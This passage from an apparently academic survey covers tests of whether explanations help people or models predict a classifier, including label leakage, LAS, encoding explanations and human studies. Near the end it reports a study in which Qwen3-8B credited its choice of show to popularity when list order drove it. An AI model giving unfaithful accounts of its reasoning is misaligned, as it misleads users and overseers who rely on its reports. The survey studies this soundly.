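The easiest way to predict an accurate model's outputs is to ignore the model and do the task yourself. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used a film-review classifier that labels 93.5% of reviews correctly. Like the annotators in Treviso and Martins's study, someone who only judges the reviews can match the classifier's labels almost that often.

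The simulation gain doesn't count what the simulator could already do without explanations. But if the simulator already matches the classifier on 93.5% of reviews, explanations can add at most 6.5 points. An explanation can also help the simulator do the task without revealing anything about the model. Suppose a model correctly answers a hard history question, and a program attaches a relevant sentence from an encyclopedia as the explanation. A simulator who didn't know the answer learns it from the sentence and so predicts the model's output correctly, even if the model relied on something else.

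The usual fix is to choose test items so that the model is right on half and wrong on half, as Hase and Bansal did in their human study. A simulator who always gives the correct answer then scores 50%. The encyclopedia sentence stops helping overall, because on the model's mistakes it leads the simulator away from the model's output. However, the score no longer measures how well users would predict the model in ordinary use, where mistakes are rarer. The fix also assumes that the simulator and the model don't make the same mistakes.

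### When the explanation gives away the answer

Label leakage lets a simulator copy the answer from the explanation, and it is hard to remove because good explanations also reveal the answer. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that human-written explanations for two datasets revealed the answer about 85% and 97% of the time. They don't consider this a fault, but they wanted to know whether an explanation's content helps the simulator beyond revealing the answer.

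Their task models were versions of T5, a language model, which answered questions and explained the answers. The simulator was another copy of T5, trained to predict the task model's outputs. It predicted each output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator could predict the output from the explanation alone. For item $i$, the effect of the explanation is

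$$g_i = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]$$

The first term is 1 if the simulator correctly predicts the output $\hat{y}_i$ from the input $x_i$ and the explanation $\hat{e}_i$, and 0 otherwise. The second is the same for the input alone. Leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, averages these effects separately for the $n_1$ items whose explanations leak ($k_i = 1$) and the $n_0$ items whose explanations don't ($k_i = 0$), and then takes the mean of the two averages:

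$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,k_i=0} g_i + \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,k_i=1} g_i\right)$$

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak. With the explanations, the simulator's accuracy rises by 0.30 on those 80 items and falls by 0.05 on the other 20. The raw simulation gain is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.23. The adjusted score gives the two groups equal weight, so it is (0.30 − 0.05)/2 = 0.125.

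Hase and colleagues applied this to the sentence pairs in SNLI and to multiple-choice questions that require common sense. The table gives the simulator's accuracy with explanations, in percent, and the adjusted score in percentage points. In the first row, the simulator had to predict people's answers.

| Source of the explanations | SNLI, accuracy | SNLI, LAS | Common sense, accuracy | Common sense, LAS |
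|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| Task model, explaining the answer it chose | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| Task model, explaining without reference to its answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |
| Separate explainer, one explanation per possible answer | 99.84 | 6.74 | 88.53 | 10.32 |

On the common-sense questions, the explanations with the highest simulator accuracy had a leakage-adjusted score (LAS) close to zero. To check the automatic simulator, three of the researchers predicted the model's answers themselves on 600 items. Their judgments of which explanations leaked the answer correlated fairly well with the simulator's (0.53), but the item-by-item effects of explanations on accuracy correlated less well (0.29). Crowd workers' ratings of explanation quality had little to do with LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation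 gave away the answer.

However, the adjustment has a basic flaw. Averaging only halves the gain from explanations that leak, and that whole gain may come from the leak. In the worked example, the score is positive even though the explanations that didn't leak made the simulator worse. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the score is undefined if every explanation leaks and can be high if all but one do. When 97% of explanations leak, the other 3% determine half the score, so a few items can change it a lot.

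Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found a case where LAS scores worse explanations higher than better ones. One question in their data is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human explanations, which list relevant facts such as that people can ride horses, got a LAS of 0.024. Sentences that merely combined the question with its answer, such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", got 0.131.

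Jiang and colleagues propose a different fix. They use a small model to find the words that give away the answer, and another model to rewrite those words to suit each possible answer. They then train the simulator on all the versions so that it learns to ignore those words. On their measure, the facts scored 0.115 and the restatements 0.043. Adding "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" to the facts hardly changed their score (0.119). However, they measured how well explanations support the correct answer, so these results don't show that the facts explain any particular model's output.

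### Highlighted words can leak too

The choice of which words to highlight can reveal a model's output. Pruthi and colleagues tried a trivial code that highlights the first tenth of a review if the classifier's output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. Anyone who knows the code can read every output from these highlights, but they have nothing to do with why the classifier gave it. Sun and colleagues let their simulator see highlights on the test items because highlights contain only words from the input, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same procedure.

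A program can also develop such a code without anyone intending it. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a program trained to select informative features can encode the class in its choice of a single feature, provided that the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, illustrate the problem with a medical example. A program "explains" diagnoses by selecting the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and their hair color when a cold is more likely. Neither feature is evidence of pneumonia, but someone who knows which one the program selected can predict the diagnosis as accurately as someone with the whole record. Puli and colleagues say that an explanation is encoding if, for some selections,

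$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

Here $y$ is the label, $x_v = a$ means that the features in the set $v$ have the values $a$, and $E_v$ records whether the program selected that set. The formula means that the selection carries information about the label that the values of the selected features don't.

They also proved that ROAR, the test that deletes features and retrains the classifier, can give an encoding explanation the best possible score. Their proof uses three coin tosses, $a$, $b$ and $c$. When $c$ is heads, the label usually equals $a$, and when $c$ is tails, it usually equals $b$. An explanation that selects only the toss the label usually equals gets the best possible score, because the remaining features don't predict the label. But since the explanation never selects $c$, a reader wouldn't learn from it that $c$ determines whether $a$ or $b$ predicts the label.

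Ordinary attributions can mislead in a milder way. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, note that SHAP, LIME and many similar methods score features for or against one chosen class, so the top features tend to leave out evidence for the other classes. In their example, a hospital note contains "denies chest pain", and the patient has a 55% chance of being readmitted. An explanation that highlights "chest pain" but not "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. They proved that this can happen even if the method uses only the class that the model predicts. A reader may therefore predict the right class but be far too sure of it.

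### Withholding explanations at test time

Pruthi and colleagues prevent this kind of leakage by providing explanations only during training. They compare the procedure to university admissions. A student studies past applications, along with the committee's decisions and reasons, and then has to predict the committee's decisions on new applications without seeing any reasons. A reason like "We received far too many applications" would not help the student predict those decisions.

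In their experiments the task model is the teacher $T$ and another model is the student $S$. One copy of the student learns from inputs and the teacher's outputs, and another also learns from explanations. The simulation accuracy of either copy is

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

which is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree. The value of the explanations is the difference between the two copies' accuracies. The student can learn from highlights in two ways. Researchers can train its attention to concentrate on the highlighted words, or they can make it predict which words the explanation highlights as a second task.

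They first tried highlights that people had made to justify their own labels. With 600 reviews, training the student's attention on these highlights raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlighting, which suggests that the test responds to quality. They then used a classifier as the teacher and had each method highlight 10% of the words. The accuracies below, in percent, are for a student based on BERT, a common language model, with attention training:

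| Highlights | 1,000 reviews | 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 88.3 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 |

The trivial code would get a perfect score in Treviso and Martins's communication test, but here it made the student worse at reproducing the model's predictions. LIME was no better than no explanation.

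Pruthi and colleagues trained the student through its own attention, which might have given attention explanations an unfair advantage. They respond that attention highlights also helped a recurrent student with no attention component, raising its accuracy after 4,000 reviews from 71.1% to 78.1%. But random words raised the same student's accuracy to 75.8% and the trivial code raised it to 77.4%, so most of the improvement probably came from having a second task to learn. The evidence for attention was better after 8,000 reviews, when accuracy was 88.3% with attention highlights, 86.4% with random words and 85.7% with the trivial code.

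The ranking of methods was moderately stable, with an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.52 across students and ways of training them. The benefit of explanations depends heavily on how many examples the student has seen. In a question-answering task, explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples, 2.9 points with 4,000, and nothing with 16,000.

Pruthi and colleagues also tried the procedure on 30 crowd workers. Each worker saw 40 reviews with the classifier's outputs and highlights, then predicted its outputs on 20 new reviews, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME, 69% with attention and 75% with random highlights. The differences were not statistically significant, so this small study gives no evidence that people learned more from real explanations than from random ones.

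Withholding explanations prevents leakage but changes what the test measures. A student learns about the model from hundreds of explained cases, whereas a refused loan applicant receives one explanation of one decision. Counterfactual simulation is closer to the applicant's situation because the user sees an explanation of the decision on one application and predicts the decision on a changed version of it. This also gives some protection against leakage, because the user already knows the original decision.

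### When the simulator is a language model

Language models make cheap simulators, but they can already do many of the tasks in these tests. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare concept-based explanations. Such an explanation identifies patterns in the task model's internal activity, describes each in a few words, and shows how strongly it counts for or against each class. The experiment covered 24,560 combinations of datasets, models, explanation methods and other settings, far too many for a human study, and cost about $7.

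Each test has three phases. The simulator first reads a description of the task, sometimes with the main concepts for each class. It may then see examples with the task model's outputs, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each one. Finally, it predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanation of them. In half of the experiments, Poché and colleagues replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0" so that the simulator could not classify the texts itself.

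The researchers ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others in matched tests. Non-negative matrix factorization, which builds each internal state by adding up concepts and never subtracting them, came first. Sparse autoencoders were among the next best, and two older methods for compressing data did worse than giving no explanation. The ranking was similar with two versions of Google's Gemini as simulators. But the explanations clearly helped only when the class names were hidden. They made no detectable difference with real names, so the researchers suspected that GPT-4o-mini was classifying the texts directly, without using the concepts.

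*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a September 2026 replication by Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, looked into this suspicion using six datasets and four open-weight simulators (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B). It also added attributions and written reasons. The task model was wrong on half of the items, so a simulator that always chose the correct class would score 0.5.

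With only a task description and the class names, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing any of the task model's outputs. Even a simulator that matched all of the task model's correct predictions would have to match at least 40% of its mistakes to reach 0.7, since 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. Balancing the items therefore doesn't fully prevent a simulator from succeeding by doing the task, because two models can make the same mistakes. Simulators did worse on IMDB film reviews, which have only two classes. They matched the task model on only 45% to 53% of reviews, with or without explanations, even though those that had seen only the class names gave the correct label more than 90% of the time.

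Explanations did little to improve the simulators' scores. Concepts generally raised the score by one to three points for Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4. Attributions helped significantly only with Qwen, and written reasons didn't reliably help any simulator. Llama did worse with every kind of explanation. The content of the concepts hardly seemed to matter. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described its main concept for dentists with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class, yet both methods scored 0.712.

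These results could mean the explanations contained little useful information, or that the simulators didn't use it. Poché and colleagues think the second is more likely, because the same pattern appeared with three kinds of explanation and three of the four simulators. They found the clearest gains on emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't rely as much on its own judgment. They also tried explicitly telling the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even when the simulator disagreed with it, but this generally lowered the scores. They concede that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations.

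Hiding the class names causes a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which each "concept" is just the name of a class. When the simulator is given the real class names, this baseline is redundant, and it scored within 0.002 of no explanation. When the names are hidden, the baseline reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon", and the simulator can classify the texts as it would with the real names. The baseline then scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real concept method. Banning class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" also reveal which class is meant. Withholding explanations of the test items doesn't solve it either, since the simulator has already learned what the labels stand for.

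The ConSim rankings therefore partly measure how well concepts reveal the hidden names. Poché and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- include extra items that the task model gets wrong
- report a baseline that only leaks the labels
- use several simulators, preferably strong ones, and report their results separately
- repeat the test enough times for stable estimates, and report effect sizes as well as significance
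- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from prior knowledge

Their own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. Stronger simulators might use explanations better, but they would also be better at solving the task directly.

### Is predicting a model the same as understanding it?

Even if a test avoided all of these problems, a user might predict a model's outputs without understanding the model, just as someone can use a barometer to predict a storm without knowing what causes it. Three cases make this objection more precise.

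A loan model with ten yes-or-no inputs has 1,024 possible input combinations, and a table can list its output for each one. A clerk with this table can predict every decision and answer any counterfactual question by looking at another row, without noticing that a high card balance matters more than time in a job. The clerk could discover this by comparing rows, but neither task requires it.

A user may also predict correctly by coincidence. Suppose the classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow, but a user believes it recognizes the animal's face. If every wolf in the test photographs is standing in snow and no husky is, the user will predict every output correctly despite this false belief.

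A model's raw weights are perfectly faithful, but a person given them would fail the test, which seems the right result. A program, however, could load the weights and reproduce every output, so a test with a machine simulator would rank them above every readable explanation. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they only test explanations that people can understand, such as highlighted words. Some of their students also have a different architecture from the teacher, which makes copying its weights useless. They note that for a linear model with a few parameters, the weights are a reasonable explanation.

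It is hard to predict a model's outputs across many varied counterfactuals without understanding what the model responds to. A table for 40 yes-or-no inputs would need about a trillion rows, and no table could cover every possible film review. Guessing is unlikely to work either, since the chance of getting 20 independent yes-or-no outputs right is about one in a million. A false belief that happens to fit the data is harder to expose, because it can produce correct predictions for any number of similar items. But a user who thinks a model recognizes wolves, when it actually detects snow, will be wrong about a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. Someone who still predicts correctly when researchers vary the background, the animal and the lighting, separately and together, has probably worked out that the snow matters.

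This reply works against the lookup table and the coincidence if the counterfactuals are varied enough. Someone who knows about the snow could still be wrong about a watermark that no test photograph contained. The reply also establishes only that the user knows which inputs affect the output and in what way. The user may still not know how the model computes the output, since models with identical outputs can work differently. Some researchers require more. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, as the search for explanations that are falsifiable and describe causal mechanisms. A prediction about a changed input is falsifiable, but it can come true whatever the mechanism is. The mechanism may not matter to a loan applicant who wants to know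 what to change, but it matters to an engineer who has to find the faulty part of a network.

The reply is weakest when the simulator is a language model. It depends on the simulator having to work out what the task model responds to, but a similar model can often predict the task model's answer to a changed question by answering the question on its own. The simulator's accuracy then reflects how alike the two models are.

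## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Explanations sometimes help people predict what a model will do, but less often than the popularity of explanation methods would suggest. They have clearly helped when a classifier relied on one simple cue, or when people could work out the output from the explanation itself. In many other experiments, people predicted no better with explanations than without them.

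### Before and after explanations

Hase and Bansal ran one of the most careful of these experiments. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some students came back for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation, which gave 39 usable tests and 2,166 predictions. Part of the tests used a neural network that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The rest used a network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from a table of facts such as age and education. Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

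- LIME, showing the weights of five features
- Anchors, showing an if-then rule
- "decision boundary" explanations, which change the input step by step until the output flips
- prototypes, which show the known example that the classifier treats as most similar
- a composite of the other four

In the forward simulation test, students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's outputs, then predicted the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same outputs again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its label, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original output. Both tests measure how much the students' accuracy changed between rounds. Hong and Roth later used a similar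 two-phase design to test language models' explanations of their own answers.

Hase and Bansal used four controls. To prevent label leakage, they never showed students an explanation of the output to be predicted. They took accuracy in the first round as a baseline. They balanced the inputs between ones the model got right and ones it got wrong. They also required students to answer every item, because letting them skip some would favor explanations that apply to only a few inputs.

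Before seeing explanations, students correctly predicted about 63% of outputs for text and 71% for tabular data. The next table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points, with the margin of the 95% confidence interval. The columns split the same predictions both by type of data and by type of test.

| Explanation | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
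|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchors | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototypes | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one comparison in 20 would look significant by chance, so two out of 20 is fairly weak evidence. The intervals are wide because some combinations of data and explanation had only about three complete tests. On film reviews, for instance, LIME could have raised accuracy by ten points or lowered it by eight. The experiment makes large benefits unlikely in most of these settings, but it doesn't show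 that the other explanations are useless.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that people in this design always see the items without explanations first, so practice could raise their second score. Practice probably added little here, since accuracy hardly changed with several kinds of explanation, although a confusing explanation could have cancelled out a gain from practice. The result for prototypes applies only to classifiers that work by comparing inputs with known examples, so a developer can't simply add prototypes to an existing model.

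### An explanation that worked and one that didn't

In one counterfactual item, the model labeled the sentence "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive. Students had to predict whether the label would stay positive after the sentence was changed to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and it did. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights, which added up to 1.04 with the baseline. The only notable negative word was "sucks", at −0.23, and the edit had replaced it with a word of similar meaning, so a student could work out that nothing important had changed. The prototype was a review calling a film not great but "perfectly acceptable", and the explanation marked "but" and "funny" as the words that made the two sentences similar. The edit kept both words. With LIME or prototypes, five of six answers were right, up from three of six.

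The explanations failed on "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", which the model classified as positive. It classified the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 answers right, and no method improved on the first round. Under the Anchors rule, the output would very probably be positive if the sentence contained "bittersweet", but the rule didn't apply to the edited version, which lacked that word. LIME gave five words weights smaller than 0.04 and the baseline 0.91, so it did not show that changing three of those words would flip the output. The decision boundary explanation flipped the output with different edits ("sappy", "link", "unique"), and students could not tell from it whether "teary" and "devoid" would do the same.

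Hase and Bansal conclude that explanations need to separate what is sufficient for an output from what is necessary. They also concede that no reviewer would write sentences like the edited ones, which they included because the model has to output something for any input. Users are less likely to need to predict what the model will do with such sentences.

Feldhus, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *INTERROLANG*, built a system that answers follow-up questions about text classifiers. They found that people could identify a hidden prediction more reliably from a dialogue than from a single explanation. Part of this improvement may come from leakage, since one of the system's sample explanations for a post labeled as hate speech mentions "multiple instances of insults", which nearly states the label.

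### Learning from the model's outputs

Hase and Bansal seem to go too far in saying that no earlier study had used the same examples without explanations as a baseline. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had made a very similar comparison in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* Their model answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of 280 online workers got one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 photographs for practice and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

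Simply showing workers the model's answer after each practice guess made their predictions much more accurate. Their accuracy rose from about 63% to 76% at predicting whether the model would be right, and from 21% to 51% at predicting its exact answer. Workers learned the model's habits. For example, it usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the photograph showed.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested two kinds of heatmap and a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, with the answers unnamed. None made a significant difference to how well workers predicted what the model would do, whether they saw the explanations during practice, during the test or both. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they easily saw patterns in the explanations that weren't there, which may help explain the result. Each heatmap also describes only one photograph, whereas the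 model's tendencies become visible only over many.

People who study explained examples also see the model's outputs, and they may learn mostly from those. If so, comparing them with people who saw no examples would overstate how much the explanations helped.

### Where to look and what to look for

Colin and colleagues, whose participants also learned from examples, found that heatmaps sometimes do help. They tested 1,150 online workers on three image classifiers. One told huskies from wolves by the background, like the classifier in Ribeiro and colleagues' well-known test. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Workers studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps, and did this three times. Each worker saw one kind of heatmap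 or none, which removes the problem of practice. An extra group got heatmaps that only marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the classifier. Accuracy in the last round, in percent, was:

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Eye-catching parts | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
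| GradCAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, three of the six methods significantly helped with huskies and wolves, three helped with leaves, and none helped with foxes. Only SmoothGrad helped in two of these cases, although it had done badly in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test.

The likely explanation is that, as Rudin pointed out, a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the classifier but not what about that part mattered. If the heatmap highlights the snow instead of the animal, a viewer immediately understands the rule. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or color. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This is a correlation across only three datasets, but it fits the pattern of results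 well.

Prior knowledge also differed between the three cases. Most people can tell a husky from a wolf, and they tend to assume that the classifier looks at the animal too, until a heatmap corrects them. With the leaves, people had few assumptions to correct, and those without heatmaps already reached 79%, so explanations could help less.

Scores for faithfulness, measured by deleting pixels, didn't predict which heatmaps helped people. If anything, the more faithful methods helped slightly less. But the methods also produce heatmaps that look different, which could have affected the results. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only faithfulness. They generated wiggly curves, each with a peak or a valley hidden at a random position, and a simulated classifier labeled each curve by which of the two it contained. A heatmap marked the position.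 Some of the 200 participants saw heatmaps that were exactly right, and others saw heatmaps shifted to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of the correct stretch. The heatmap never revealed the label, and no participant had prior knowledge of such curves.

Average accuracy was 69% with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The drop from 100% to 85% overlap could be due to chance, but the drops from 100% to 70% and 55% were clear. Faithfulness therefore matters to users, at least when they have nothing else to rely on. But it was far from enough, since only 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the labels even with fully correct heatmaps. Most of the others failed to work out which feature mattered in the highlighted area.

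Of those 23 successful people, only 12 could correctly describe the peaks and valleys afterwards. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. Some of them may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. Still, the result gives some support to the worry that people can predict what a model will do without understanding it. Baer and colleagues didn't test a group without heatmaps, so they can't say whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just didn't help.

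### Tables and bars that add up

LIME's success with tables in Hase and Bansal's experiment has a near match in a newer study. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, tested 335 online participants on three datasets, using only five facts per case. Some participants saw a bar for each fact, pointing towards one label or the other. Others saw bars for the size of each fact's support but not its direction, and a third group never saw explanations. After ten practice cases per session, participants who had seen bars predicted outputs both with and without them. Accuracy in percent was:

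| Data | Never saw bars | Practiced with directed bars, tested without | Tested with directed bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 68.4 | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| Wine quality | 61.3 | 66.7 | 83.8 |
| Forest type | 58.0 | 56.6 | 94.7 |

The high accuracy in the last column mostly reflects label leakage. The bars add up to roughly the model's output, so people only had to judge which side was longer. In an earlier part of the study, 20 students talked through the task, and all of those who saw directed bars settled on this method. When the bars didn't show direction, people's accuracy at test fell to 61.7% for forest types and 65.4% for wine. The researchers estimated that 22% to 35% of sessions with undirected bars best fitted a strategy that ignored the bars.

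The middle column is a better test of what people learned about the model. On the income data, practicing with bars was associated with a gain of 11.3 points, almost the same as the 11.25 that Hase and Bansal found with LIME on the same dataset. Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used LIME on this dataset, with a different model. They describe a lasting benefit from explanations, but in their pairwise tests none of the three differences between the first two columns was significant. The undirected bars did produce one significant gain, on wine. On forest types, people who had practiced with directed bars fell back to slightly below the level of those who had never seen any.

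Explanations probably work well for tables because every case has the same columns. A student who learns that education counted heavily for one person can apply this to the next, but the next film review may not contain "bittersweet". Text explanations can do much better when they explain the prediction people are asked about, as in Treviso and Martins's study, where people recovered most film-review predictions from a few of the review's words. Familiarity may matter as well. Most people have a rough idea of how age, education and marriage relate to income, so they can remember an explanation that uses them, but few know how shade on a hillside relates to the type of forest. However, the forest data was also explained with a different method, SHAP, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

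### How much people can take in

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, students couldn't look back at the examples while predicting, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. This may be why prototypes didn't help in the forward test but did in the counterfactual test, where students saw the explanation next to the edited input. Colin and colleagues let workers consult the earlier images during the test to reduce this problem.

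Explanations can also be slow to use, even when people can see them in full. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* reports experiments that used 900 recruited online workers, of whom 367 passed the practice questions and other checks. Participants answered questions about a system that recommends food or medicine to aliens, with its rules in view. Adding newly defined concepts to the rules slowed people down by around 20 seconds, and making the rules longer slowed them by around 10. Repeating the same condition in several rules added a few seconds at most. Surprisingly, people were faster when a rule spelled out a concept in full each time than when the concept was named and defined separately.

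None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, probably because the instructions told workers to put accuracy first. Workers made more mistakes judging whether a changed input would change the answer than working out the answer for a given input. These experiments can help designers choose between ways of writing rules, but they can't show whether explanations help, because every participant saw one. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants did a harder counterfactual task, editing the inputs themselves to change the model's output. This is closer to the task Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed.

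Too much detail can make even a simple model harder to predict. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 online participants and a linear model that estimates New York apartment prices. Some participants saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its estimates. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but both versions gave the same rounded estimates for typical apartments, so only the presentation varied.

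In two of the experiments, participants guessed the model's estimates. Those who saw the weights of the two-fact model guessed best, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers had predicted that showing the small model's weights would help, but they noticed only afterwards that showing all eight weights hurt. The harm appeared in both experiments, which makes it more credible.

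Seeing the model's weights unexpectedly made participants worse at correcting one of its mistakes. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced it because it added the full value of each bathroom. When participants then gave their own price, those who had seen the weights stayed closer to the model's mistaken estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted them from the strange layout. These participants had also just predicted the model's excessive price accurately, and writing it down may have pulled their own estimates upwards. Participants who hadn't seen the weights wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the layout, so they predicted its price badly, but they priced the apartment better themselves.

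The effect didn't appear in the third experiment, in which people gave their own price before seeing the model. It returned in the fourth, but a message pointing out the unusual layout largely removed it. So transparency doesn't always make errors harder to notice, and when it does, a warning may be enough to fix the problem. But predicting a model's output is different from noticing that the output is wrong. Whether explanations improve the decisions people make with a model is a separate question.

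### Do people know which explanations help?

Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it revealed the reasons behind the model's output, but higher ratings did not reliably go with better predictions. If they had, researchers could ask for ratings and skip the harder tests. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range was similar for tabular data. The composite explanations got the second-highest average rating on tabular data, 5.10, but raised accuracy by only a third of a point. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that these ranges do not rule out a modest relationship between ratings and accuracy.

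Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings were weakly related to their accuracy, and that the relationship depended on the quality of the explanation. The correlations were 0.28 to 0.43 with fully correct heatmaps, but most were close to zero with less correct ones. At 55% overlap, where people did barely better than guessing, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with fully correct heatmaps. Ratings were therefore least informative about bad explanations, which researchers most need to catch.

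People's ratings of explanations may partly measure how easy the explanations are to use. In the alien experiments, people's difficulty ratings largely followed how long they took to answer, although faster work also meant a higher hourly wage. People may be better at judging their own answers than at judging explanations. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of bird photographs, participants' confidence on a four-point scale averaged 2.95 when they answered correctly and 2.32 when they didn't.

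## Do language models' explanations of their own answers help others predict them?

A language model can explain its own answers when a user asks why. The explanation is fluent, arrives within seconds, and doesn't require the user to interpret a heatmap or have access to the model's parameters. For many people, these self-explanations are probably the only explanations of predictions they will ever see.

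A language model's explanation of its own answer need not match the computation that produced the answer. LIME can also misdescribe a model, but it builds its explanation by querying the model many times. A language model writes a self-explanation in the same way as any other text, so it may just give the kind of reason people usually give for such an answer. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. Anyone who believed that reasoning would have expected the order of the list to make no difference, but when the show was moved to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

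### Precision and generality

Chen and colleagues ran an early version of the prediction test on self-explanations in 2023. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation misled the reader about how the model would answer.

They defined two scores. Let $C^*$ be the set of related questions for which a reader can infer the model's answer from the explanation. For a question $x'$ in that set, let $h(x')$ be the answer the reader infers and $o_{x'}$ the answer the model gives. Then

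$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}], \qquad \text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'')$$

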